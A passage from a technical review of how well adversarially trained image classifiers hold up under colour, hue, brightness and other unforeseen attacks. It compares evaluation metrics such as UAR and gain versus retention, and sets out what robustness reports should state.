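| Accuracy under attack | 8.4% | 70.8% |

The papers' results nearly rule out different checkpoints as the main cause of the gap. The gap is equally large for undefended models, with accuracy of 5.7% for VGG16 under the random search and 81.8% and 75.8% for Hsiung and colleagues' two networks under the hue attack, so the cause affects both defended and undefended models. The four L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models in the 2023 study also score within about five points of each other, between 65.7% and 70.8%, despite different architectures and training methods. Switching checkpoints might well change accuracy by five points, but it is very unlikely to change it by 62.

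The gradient attack is weaker than its ten steps would suggest, because each step moves the hue by a fixed 45 degrees in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose the attack starts at a shift of 20 degrees, the loss peaks at 50, and the model fails only between 35 and 60. The first step goes to 65 degrees. The gradient there points back towards the peak, so the second step returns to 20, and the attack alternates between those two hues for all ten steps. It never tries a hue that fools the model, although such hues cover 7% of the wheel. Fifty random hues would include at least one of them with a probability of about 97%.

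The loss can also have several peaks as the hue changes, because an object may look like one class in green and another in blue. Hsiung and colleagues plotted their attack from 20 starting points and describe the loss surface as highly complex and non-convex. An attack from one random start tends to climb a nearby peak and may miss a higher one. The papers establish this weakness, but we can't tell from them how many of the 62 points it explains.

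The 70.8% comes from hue changes alone. The narrow saturation range in the 2023 study reduced accuracy only slightly by itself, and adding it to the hue attack on ImageNet lowered the Mądry-trained model's accuracy only from 38.1% to 33.9%. Neither paper separately measures the effect of the much larger saturation shifts in the random search.

The random search does include many tries that barely touch saturation. On try i, the shift lies between −i/1000 and i/1000, so the expected number of tries with a shift of at most 0.1 is

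$$101+\sum_{i=101}^{999}\frac{100}{i}\approx 330$$

An image that is still classified correctly after all 1,000 tries has therefore been tested with about 330 random hues at nearly its original saturation, close to one per degree. This makes it plausible that hue changes caused much of the drop in accuracy, but a log of the successful shifts would be better evidence. The published curve of success against number of tries can't separate the effects of hue and saturation, because the saturation range widens as the tries accumulate.

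A red pixel has a hue of 0. If hue wraps, a shift of −120 degrees makes the pixel blue. If the code clips hue at 0, the pixel stays red, and no allowed shift can make it blue. But clipping also merges different colours, which may itself confuse a classifier, so the formula isn't enough to predict whether clipping makes the attack weaker or stronger. Someone could check the code behind the 2023 results to find out which operation it used, but would have to rerun the attack to measure how much the choice matters.

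A rerun on one checkpoint, preferably Mądry's released network, could separate the causes:

1. Run the ten-step hue attack as published.
2. Try all 360 hues in one-degree steps with wrapping, leaving saturation alone.
3. Repeat the sweep at several saturation factors between 0.7 and 1.3, including 1.
4. Repeat it with saturation shifts between −1 and 1, including 0.

The drop from the first result to the second would show the effect of search effort, and the further drop to the fourth would show the effect of unrestricted saturation. Repeating the second test with clipping, and then on the ResNet-50, would test the other two causes. Trying 360 hues on every image in the CIFAR-10 test set takes 3.6 million classifications. Trying 21 saturation values per hue would raise that to 75.6 million, which is manageable for images this small.

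Search effort is probably the largest cause of the gap between 70.8% and 8.4%. Until someone runs these tests, 70.8% is best read as a loose upper bound on accuracy under hue changes, and 8.4% as accuracy against a persistent attacker who can also change the colours' saturation.

### Accuracy curves

Testing at a single distortion budget can give the wrong impression, even if the search for adversarial examples is perfect. Kang and colleagues tested an L2-trained ImageNet-100 model under elastic warping. The model seemed to resist small distortions well, but its accuracy collapsed at larger ones. It held up much better under L2 noise.

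Plotting accuracy against budget avoids this. In the ReColorAdv experiment, the undefended ResNet-32 is 7.4 points more accurate than the L-infinity-trained one on clean images, where the budget is zero, but 47.6 points less accurate at a bound of 0.06. The two curves must cross between those budgets, at a point that one row of a results table can't show. That crossing point is the attack strength at which L-infinity training starts to improve accuracy.

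A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The curve can therefore also be used to check the attack, because a rise in measured accuracy means the attack's search failed.

For a change with one parameter, such as brightness, a single sweep gives the whole curve of accuracy against attack budget. A tester tries 41 shifts from −0.2 to 0.2 and records, for each image, the size of the smallest shift that causes an error. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images for which this size exceeds the budget. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sweep takes 410,000 classifications.

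Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, applied the idea on a large scale. Their leaderboard covers 16 defended models and nine types of attack, including ReColorAdv, each at 20 strengths, which makes 2,880 evaluations. It summarizes them with a competitiveness ratio, which divides a model's accuracy under each attack P by the best accuracy that any model can reach under it:

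$$\mathrm{CR}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here h is the model and acc* is the best accuracy, estimated by adversarial training. A second version takes the lowest ratio instead of the mean. A stability constant measures how sharply accuracy changes between an attack used in training and one of similar difficulty. If accuracy falls from 70% to 69% as the L2 budget rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the constant for that pair is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

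Dai and colleagues (2023) report that every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. That result depends heavily on the suite's strongest settings, because one very strong attack is enough to produce it. The full curves are more useful to readers interested in a particular attack strength.

They also argue that whole-image changes, such as rotation and hue shifts, are weaker attacks than ReColorAdv. This holds for undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, which have 44.2% accuracy under the five whole-image changes and 0.4% under ReColorAdv. The order reverses for L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s, which have 21.3% accuracy under the whole-image changes and 54.5% under ReColorAdv. An attack's strength therefore depends on the model, and a suite that drops attacks because they are weak against undefended models may drop the ones that hurt Lp-trained models most.

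### The UAR score

Kang and colleagues condense a curve into one number, which they call Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). It adds up a model's accuracies at six budgets and divides by the same sum for models trained on the attack itself:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A is the attack, M is the model, and ε₁ to ε₆ are the budgets. The adversarial training accuracy (ATA) at each test budget is the best accuracy that a fixed architecture achieves at that budget when trained on A. The training budget may differ from the test budget if that gives higher accuracy.

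To choose the six budgets, Kang and colleagues first set a range. It starts at the largest budget at which a model trained on the attack stays within 3 points of the normal 87% accuracy on ImageNet-100, and ends where such a model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people. They repeatedly double the budget from the bottom of the range to the top and keep the six values whose ATAs best match those of the L-infinity attack, so that a score of 50 means roughly the same for different attacks.

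Take two invented models:

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the attack (ATA) | 84% | 82% | 78% | 70% | 58% | 42% | 414 | 100 |
| Model X | 80% | 74% | 65% | 50% | 32% | 15% | 316 | 76.3 |
| Model Y | 70% | 66% | 60% | 52% | 40% | 28% | 316 | 76.3 |

X does better against mild attacks and Y against strong ones, but they have the same UAR. Y would have a higher competitiveness ratio, because that metric takes the ratio at each budget before averaging, which gives more weight to budgets where every model does badly.

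In the original 2019 results on ImageNet-100, the average UAR over six attacks was 14.0 for an undefended ResNet-50, 42.3 for the best L-infinity-trained model and 50.7 for the best L2-trained model. Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased UAR against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the six-attack average from 42.3 to 31.8. All six attacks were targeted, and none recolours the image, so these scores don't measure robustness to recolouring.

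UAR's main weakness is that its denominator depends on how well the reference model was trained. In the 2019 ReColorAdv experiment, the model trained on CIELUV recolouring kept 45.8% accuracy under that attack, while TRADES kept 59.2%. A UAR-style ratio at that single budget gives TRADES a score of 129, which would mean that it resists the attack better than a model trained on recolouring. In the 2020 experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, TRADES kept 60.6% and the model trained on ReColorAdv kept 65.0%, for a score of 93. Training the reference model at twice the bound raised its accuracy to 81.2%, which would lower the TRADES score to 75. TRADES had almost the same accuracy in both experiments, so most of the change in its score came from better training of the reference model.

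Kang and colleagues' search over training budgets reduces this problem, but it can't make up for a poor training recipe. The fixed reference architecture also skews the scores, because a larger network can get a higher UAR through its size alone. A UAR score is therefore useful only together with the six accuracies and six reference values used to calculate it.

### What a report must state

- **Models:** the exact checkpoint, architecture, training norm, training budget and clean accuracy, and the same details for an undefended baseline of the same architecture. Croce and colleagues offer more than 80 models for download in the RobustBench Model Zoo, so a tester can often name a public one.
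- **Budget:** the range and unit of every parameter, whether the attack adds or multiplies, and whether hue wraps or clips.
- **Colour space:** the conversion from RGB and any rescaling of the coordinates.
- **Search:** the optimizer, loss, step size, number of steps or tries, number of random starts and stopping rule, with the accuracy after doubling the effort.
- **Access:** white-box or transfer, and for a transfer test the model that the attacker optimized against.
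- **Goal:** targeted or untargeted, and how the tester chose the target classes.
- **Images:** how many, how the tester selected them, and how initial errors count. Both robust accuracy and attack success rate should appear.
- **Strength curve:** accuracy at several budgets, starting from zero, for the Lp-trained and undefended models under the same attack.
- **Simple baselines:** accuracy under random settings within the budget and, for attacks that use a generator, on unedited reconstructions.
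- **Scatter:** the spread over repeated attacks and, where possible, over separately trained models.
- **Human check:** the exact question, the number of people and pictures, and the share of successful attacks that still show the original class. Fazlija and colleagues also recommend reporting how many participants the study excluded, who the others were, what they earned and how long they took.

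## Judging whether Lp robustness carries over

L-infinity training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 47.6 points under CIELUV recolouring but lowered it by 22.9 points under a combination of five whole-image changes. Each figure compares an L-infinity-trained network with an undefended one of the same architecture, under the same attack at the same strength. Both comparisons are therefore fair, and the opposite signs need an explanation. The measured size of the effect also depends on the test method.

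### Gain, drop and retention

Write C for clean accuracy and R for accuracy under attack, with the subscript u for the undefended model and p for the Lp-trained one. Three quantities are in common use:

$$\text{gain}=R_p-R_u,\qquad \text{drop: } D=C-R,\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{R}{C}$$

Gain is the carry-over, and it compares two models. Drop and retention each describe a single model. The gain splits exactly into two parts:

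$$R_p-R_u=(C_p-C_u)+(D_u-D_p)$$

The term C_p − C_u is the gap before any attack, and D_u − D_p is how many more points the undefended model lost under the attack.

| Attack and network | Clean gap | Gain | Drop, undefended | Drop, L-infinity-trained | Retention, undefended | Retention, L-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIELUV recolouring, CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | −7.4 | +47.6 | 89.2 | 34.2 | 3% | 60% |
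| Brightness, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | −8.2 | −15.1 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 97% | 89% |
| Hue, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | −8.2 | −11.0 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 86% | 81% |
| Five changes, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | −8.2 | −22.9 | 51.0 | 65.7 | 46% | 24% |
| Hue, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −13.7 | −12.8 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 67% | 61% |
| Five changes, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −13.7 | −11.6 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 27% | 14% |

The recolouring row comes from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* and the others from Hsiung and colleagues. L-infinity training lowered accuracy under the five changes on CIFAR-10 by 22.9 points, of which 8.2 come from lower clean accuracy and 14.7 from greater damage under attack.

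The two ImageNet rows show the measures disagreeing. Under hue changes, the L-infinity-trained model loses slightly fewer points than the undefended one, yet it keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy. A model can't lose more points than it started with, so a less accurate model tends to have a smaller drop. The two measures disagree in this way whenever

$$D_u\,\frac{C_p}{C_u}<D_p<D_u$$

which for this comparison means any drop between 20.7 and 25.2 points. The 0.9-point difference in drop is also too small to mean much when it comes from one trained network of each kind.

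The drop in accuracy is misleading when an attack is strong. The five changes on ImageNet lower the undefended model's accuracy by 55.5 points to 20.6%, the Mądry-trained model's by 53.4 points to 9.0%, and that of the model with fast adversarial training by 50.2 points to 3.6%. The model with the smallest drop is the least accurate of the three, both before and after the attack.

Retention has a subtler problem, because it is measured on different images for each model. The L-infinity-trained model classifies fewer clean images correctly, and those are probably the easier ones. A tester with access to both models can avoid this by counting only images that both classify correctly before the attack.

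If we assume that the undefended model correctly classifies every clean image that the L-infinity-trained model does, we can use published totals to bound how many of these shared images it still classifies correctly after they are changed. For the five changes on CIFAR-10, it would get between 41% and 51% right, against 24% for the L-infinity-trained model, a gap that image selection can't explain. For hue changes on ImageNet, it would get between 60% and 82% right, against 61%, so the L-infinity-trained model could at best be about level with it.

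A further limit applies to the gain. If a tester counts only images that a model classifies correctly both before and after the attack, R_p can't exceed C_p, so

$$\text{gain}\le C_p-R_u$$

Under the CIFAR-10 brightness attack, this limit is 87.0 − 92.1 = −5.1 points, so the carry-over would have been negative even if L-infinity training had made the network completely immune to brightness changes. The same is true for saturation, contrast and rotation, because these attacks barely hurt the undefended model. Under the five combined changes, the carry-over could have been as high as 42.8 points, so the result of −22.9 is much stronger evidence.

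Someone choosing a model to deploy needs the accuracies under attack, and therefore the gain. Retention on shared images better measures whether training made a network more sensitive to colour.

### Why recolouring and whole-image changes give opposite results

#### Pixel values and positions

Laidlaw and Feizi's explanation is that L-infinity noise and ReColorAdv both leave the pixels in place. Their ResNet-32 trained on StAdv, which moves pixels, is a good control. It had 82.7% clean accuracy but only 8.0% under CIELUV recolouring, compared with 50.6% for the L-infinity-trained network, so adversarial training in general doesn't produce the benefit.

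But a brightness change also alters pixel values without moving anything, and L-infinity training made networks worse at handling it. So this similarity may be necessary for positive carry-over, but it isn't sufficient.

#### Optimized and random changes

An undefended network is extremely weak against changes that an optimizer can tune in thousands of places. L-infinity training mainly reduces that weakness. Kang and colleagues provide a useful test, because they ran their eight core attacks on ImageNet both with random settings and with optimized ones:

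| ResNet-50 | Clean | Random settings | Optimized settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity-trained, 8/255 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2-trained, budget 5 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

L-infinity training lowers accuracy by 14.6 points when the eight kinds of change are applied with random settings, but raises it by 8.4 points when the settings are optimized. The loss with random settings comes entirely from lower clean accuracy, since all three models keep between 73% and 77% of their clean accuracy.

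The colour attacks partly fit this pattern. ReColorAdv adjusts tens of thousands of numbers and nearly always fools an undefended model. A hue attack adjusts only one, so L-infinity training has little lost accuracy to recover. This can explain why the benefit disappears under whole-image changes, but not why L-infinity-trained models lose 14.7 more points than undefended ones under the five changes on CIFAR-10.

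#### Distance from the training ball

ReColorAdv's RGB version stays closer to the perturbation ball used in training than the largest brightness and hue changes do. Adversarial training helps most against ReColorAdv, as we would expect if robustness learned inside the ball weakens with distance from it.

Distance doesn't predict the rest of the order, however. Hue changes move an image much further than brightness changes do, but L-infinity training of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 raised the hue attack's success rate by only a third and more than tripled the brightness attack's.

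Dai and colleagues (2025) have a theorem that connects carry-over to the steadiness of the class scores h. Let 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ be a network's average losses under two attacks, with 𝓛₁ the larger, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the sets of images that each attack can make from x. Then, with high probability over a random sample of n images,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

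M₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and D here is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. If the first attack is new and the second is the one used in training, training directly controls only how far the second attack can move the scores. The bound is small only if the new attack can't move them far either.

The theorem also requires a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. An error count has an upper limit but jumps at decision boundaries, which breaks the condition on M₁. The result therefore doesn't bound accuracy directly. It can explain why robustness might carry over, but it can't predict harm because it is only an upper bound.

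Their experiments support the idea that keeping scores steady far from the original image matters. The Gaussian-noise penalty helped an L-infinity-trained network under ReColorAdv far more than the adversarial penalty did. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51/255, well outside the training ball, while the adversarial penalty encourages steady scores only inside it. The penalties also differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

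#### Smooth changes and fine detail

A uniform brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, unless some values clip at black or white. The L-infinity ball includes such shifts of up to 8/255, but training probably makes little use of them and relies on fine patterns instead. PGD searches the ball for the most damaging change, which would hardly ever be a shift that faint. Even shifts of up to 51/255 make the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 misclassify only 3.3% of the images it had classified correctly.

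ReColorAdv lies between these cases, because it can change the colours of neighbouring pixels by different amounts when those colours differ. Its changes therefore follow the detail in the photograph.

Two results from other attacks are consistent with this explanation. Adversarial training reduced transfer success for the fine-grained tAdv attack but not for the smoother cAdv attack, and Lp training made classifiers more robust to changes in the late layers of an image generator but less robust to changes in the early ones. Neither experiment varied smoothness while holding perturbation size fixed, so the explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would fix the L-infinity budget and make the attacker change the image in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 pixels. If smoothness is the cause, the gain from L-infinity training should shrink as the blocks grow.

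#### Greater reliance on brightness

L-infinity training could also make a network rely more on a picture's overall colour or brightness. The evidence is decent for brightness and weak for hue. On SVHN's house numbers, brightness and contrast attacks each succeeded 4.4 times as often against the TRADES-trained network as against the undefended one, and the hue attack succeeded 1.7 times as often. On ImageNet the hue ratio is only 1.2, and the hue attack searched too few settings to support fine distinctions.

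L-infinity robustness doesn't have to make a classifier sensitive to brightness. After Hsiung and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 further on colour changes, it still had 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Brightness changes fooled it on only 2.8% of the images it had classified correctly, slightly less often than they fooled the undefended network.

#### Lower clean accuracy

The same network was less accurate on clean images than the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, yet far less sensitive to brightness. This is evidence that lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain brightness sensitivity, though training on brightness changes obviously helped here.

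A better control would be the early-stopped undefended network that Zhang and Zhu also trained on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 86.8%, almost the same as the 86.3% of their L-infinity-trained network at 8/255. Running the brightness attack on both networks would separate the effect of L-infinity training from the effect of lower clean accuracy.

### Zhang and Zhu's "saturation" test

Zhang and Zhu found that adversarially trained networks tolerate heavy "saturation", which seems to contradict the results for whole-image changes. But they use the word for something other than saturation in HSV. Their operation pushes each pixel value v towards 0 or 1:

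$$v\;\mapsto\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}+\tfrac12$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1024 it becomes 0.998. When p is very high, nearly all values are 0 or 1, so most of the picture is black, white and six vivid colours. Below 2, colours move towards mid-grey.

As p rises above 2, fine texture disappears and outlines become sharper. The adversarially trained ResNet-18s kept more of their accuracy than the undefended ones on Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, and Zhang and Zhu report the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They counted only images that each network had classified correctly at p = 2, and they plot the results without giving exact numbers. For each training method, the networks that were more robust to PGD also kept more of their accuracy as p rose, but greater PGD robustness brought no further benefit on the stylized photographs.

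The finding is about strong contrast and lost texture. For actual HSV saturation, Hsiung and colleagues found no such benefit.

The two studies' results may be consistent. During training at 8/255, an attacker can brighten one side of an edge by 8 steps and darken the other by 8, which erases any edge of up to 16 steps. Training therefore favours ignoring edges that faint. The contrast attack may multiply a picture by 0.7, which shrinks an edge of 20 steps to 14. That puts it in the range the network learned to ignore, while an undefended network can still use it. Zhang and Zhu's operation instead strengthens edges around mid-grey.

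This is a conjecture, though their salience maps give it some support. These maps show which pixels most affect a network's output, and for adversarially trained networks they were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. But faint edges can explain only part of the result. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves edges unchanged, except where values clip, yet the brightness attack fooled the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 more often than the contrast attack did (11.7% against 8.4%). Recording whether each successful attack darkened or lightened the picture would show how much of the result faint edges explain.

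### L2 against L-infinity training

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline for unforeseen attacks. Their main evidence is its higher average over the eight core attacks on ImageNet. Budgets in the two norms have no common scale, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar clean accuracy:

| Networks, averaged over the eight attacks | L-infinity budget | Clean | Attacked | L2 budget | Clean | Attacked |
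|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| same | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% | 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Kang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 86.1% | 41.5% | 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| same, with generated training images | 4/255 | 92.4% | 51.5% | 0.5 | 95.2% | 51.2% |
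| Dai and colleagues (2025), CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 85.5% | 51.4% | 0.5 | 91.1% | 49.6% |

(The averages in the last row are calculated from the individual attack results.)

On ImageNet, L2 training beats L-infinity training by about four points at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which does better depends on the budget and the training data. In one of Kang and colleagues' appendix tables, an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network scores only 21.4%, against 39.8% for an L-infinity-trained one. But the L2 network's stated budget of 2 is probably wrong or on a different scale, because its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as the undefended network's 95.8%.

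The L2-trained ResNet-50's lead on ImageNet, 13.9% to 10.0%, comes entirely from JPEG, an attack that perturbs the image in its compressed form. Under JPEG, the L2-trained model has 39.7% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained model has 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, L-infinity training is marginally ahead, at 10.4% against 10.2%. One possible reason for the JPEG gap is that JPEG stores small blocks of an image as sums of wave patterns. Small changes to many patterns can add up to a large change at a few pixels, which fits within an L2 budget but not an L-infinity one.

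None of these results favours L2 training against colour attacks. Glitch, the core attack that shifts the colour channels, left the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 with 14.4% accuracy and the L2-trained one with 12.2%. In ReColorAdv results that hold the architecture fixed, L-infinity training also did as well as L2 training or better. It is still unclear which works better against whole-image changes, because Hsiung and colleagues tested no L2-trained model.

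### Whether Lp rankings predict colour robustness

A tester might hope to skip the colour attacks and simply choose the model with the best AutoAttack result. Hsiung and colleagues argue against this, citing the low correlations among their three rankings of ten RobustBench models. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

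| Rankings compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random order and learned order | 0.16 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| Random order and AutoAttack | 0.36 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Learned order and AutoAttack | 0.38 | −0.3 to 0.8 |

The intervals aren't in the paper and were calculated with a standard approximation. They are so wide that the data are consistent with anything from a mild negative relation to a strong positive one. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.37, reaching significance would take about 30 models.

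The paper does not make clear whether the correlations use only the five whole-image changes or the version that adds L-infinity noise. If they include the noise, some agreement with AutoAttack would be unsurprising, because both would partly measure the same thing.

The top ten models have similar AutoAttack results, so a low correlation among them doesn't show that AutoAttack would be equally uninformative across the whole leaderboard.

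The individual accuracies in the same study are more useful, though they cover even fewer models. Three L-infinity-trained WideResNet-34s compare as follows:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Hue | Brightness | Five changes, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.1% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 9.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.4% | 56.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 7.9% |

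The three networks rank in opposite orders under AutoAttack and brightness changes, so choosing among them by AutoAttack would select the one that does worst under brightness changes. Three networks are too few to establish a general negative relation. The network with friendly adversarial training has the worst AutoAttack result but the best result in every other column, probably helped by its higher clean accuracy.

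Kang and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained models, those with higher Lp robustness also had higher average accuracy under their eight attacks, though none of these attacks changes the colour of the whole image. The relation does not hold once undefended models are included. An undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Its average over the eight attacks was 19.2%, nearly twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50.
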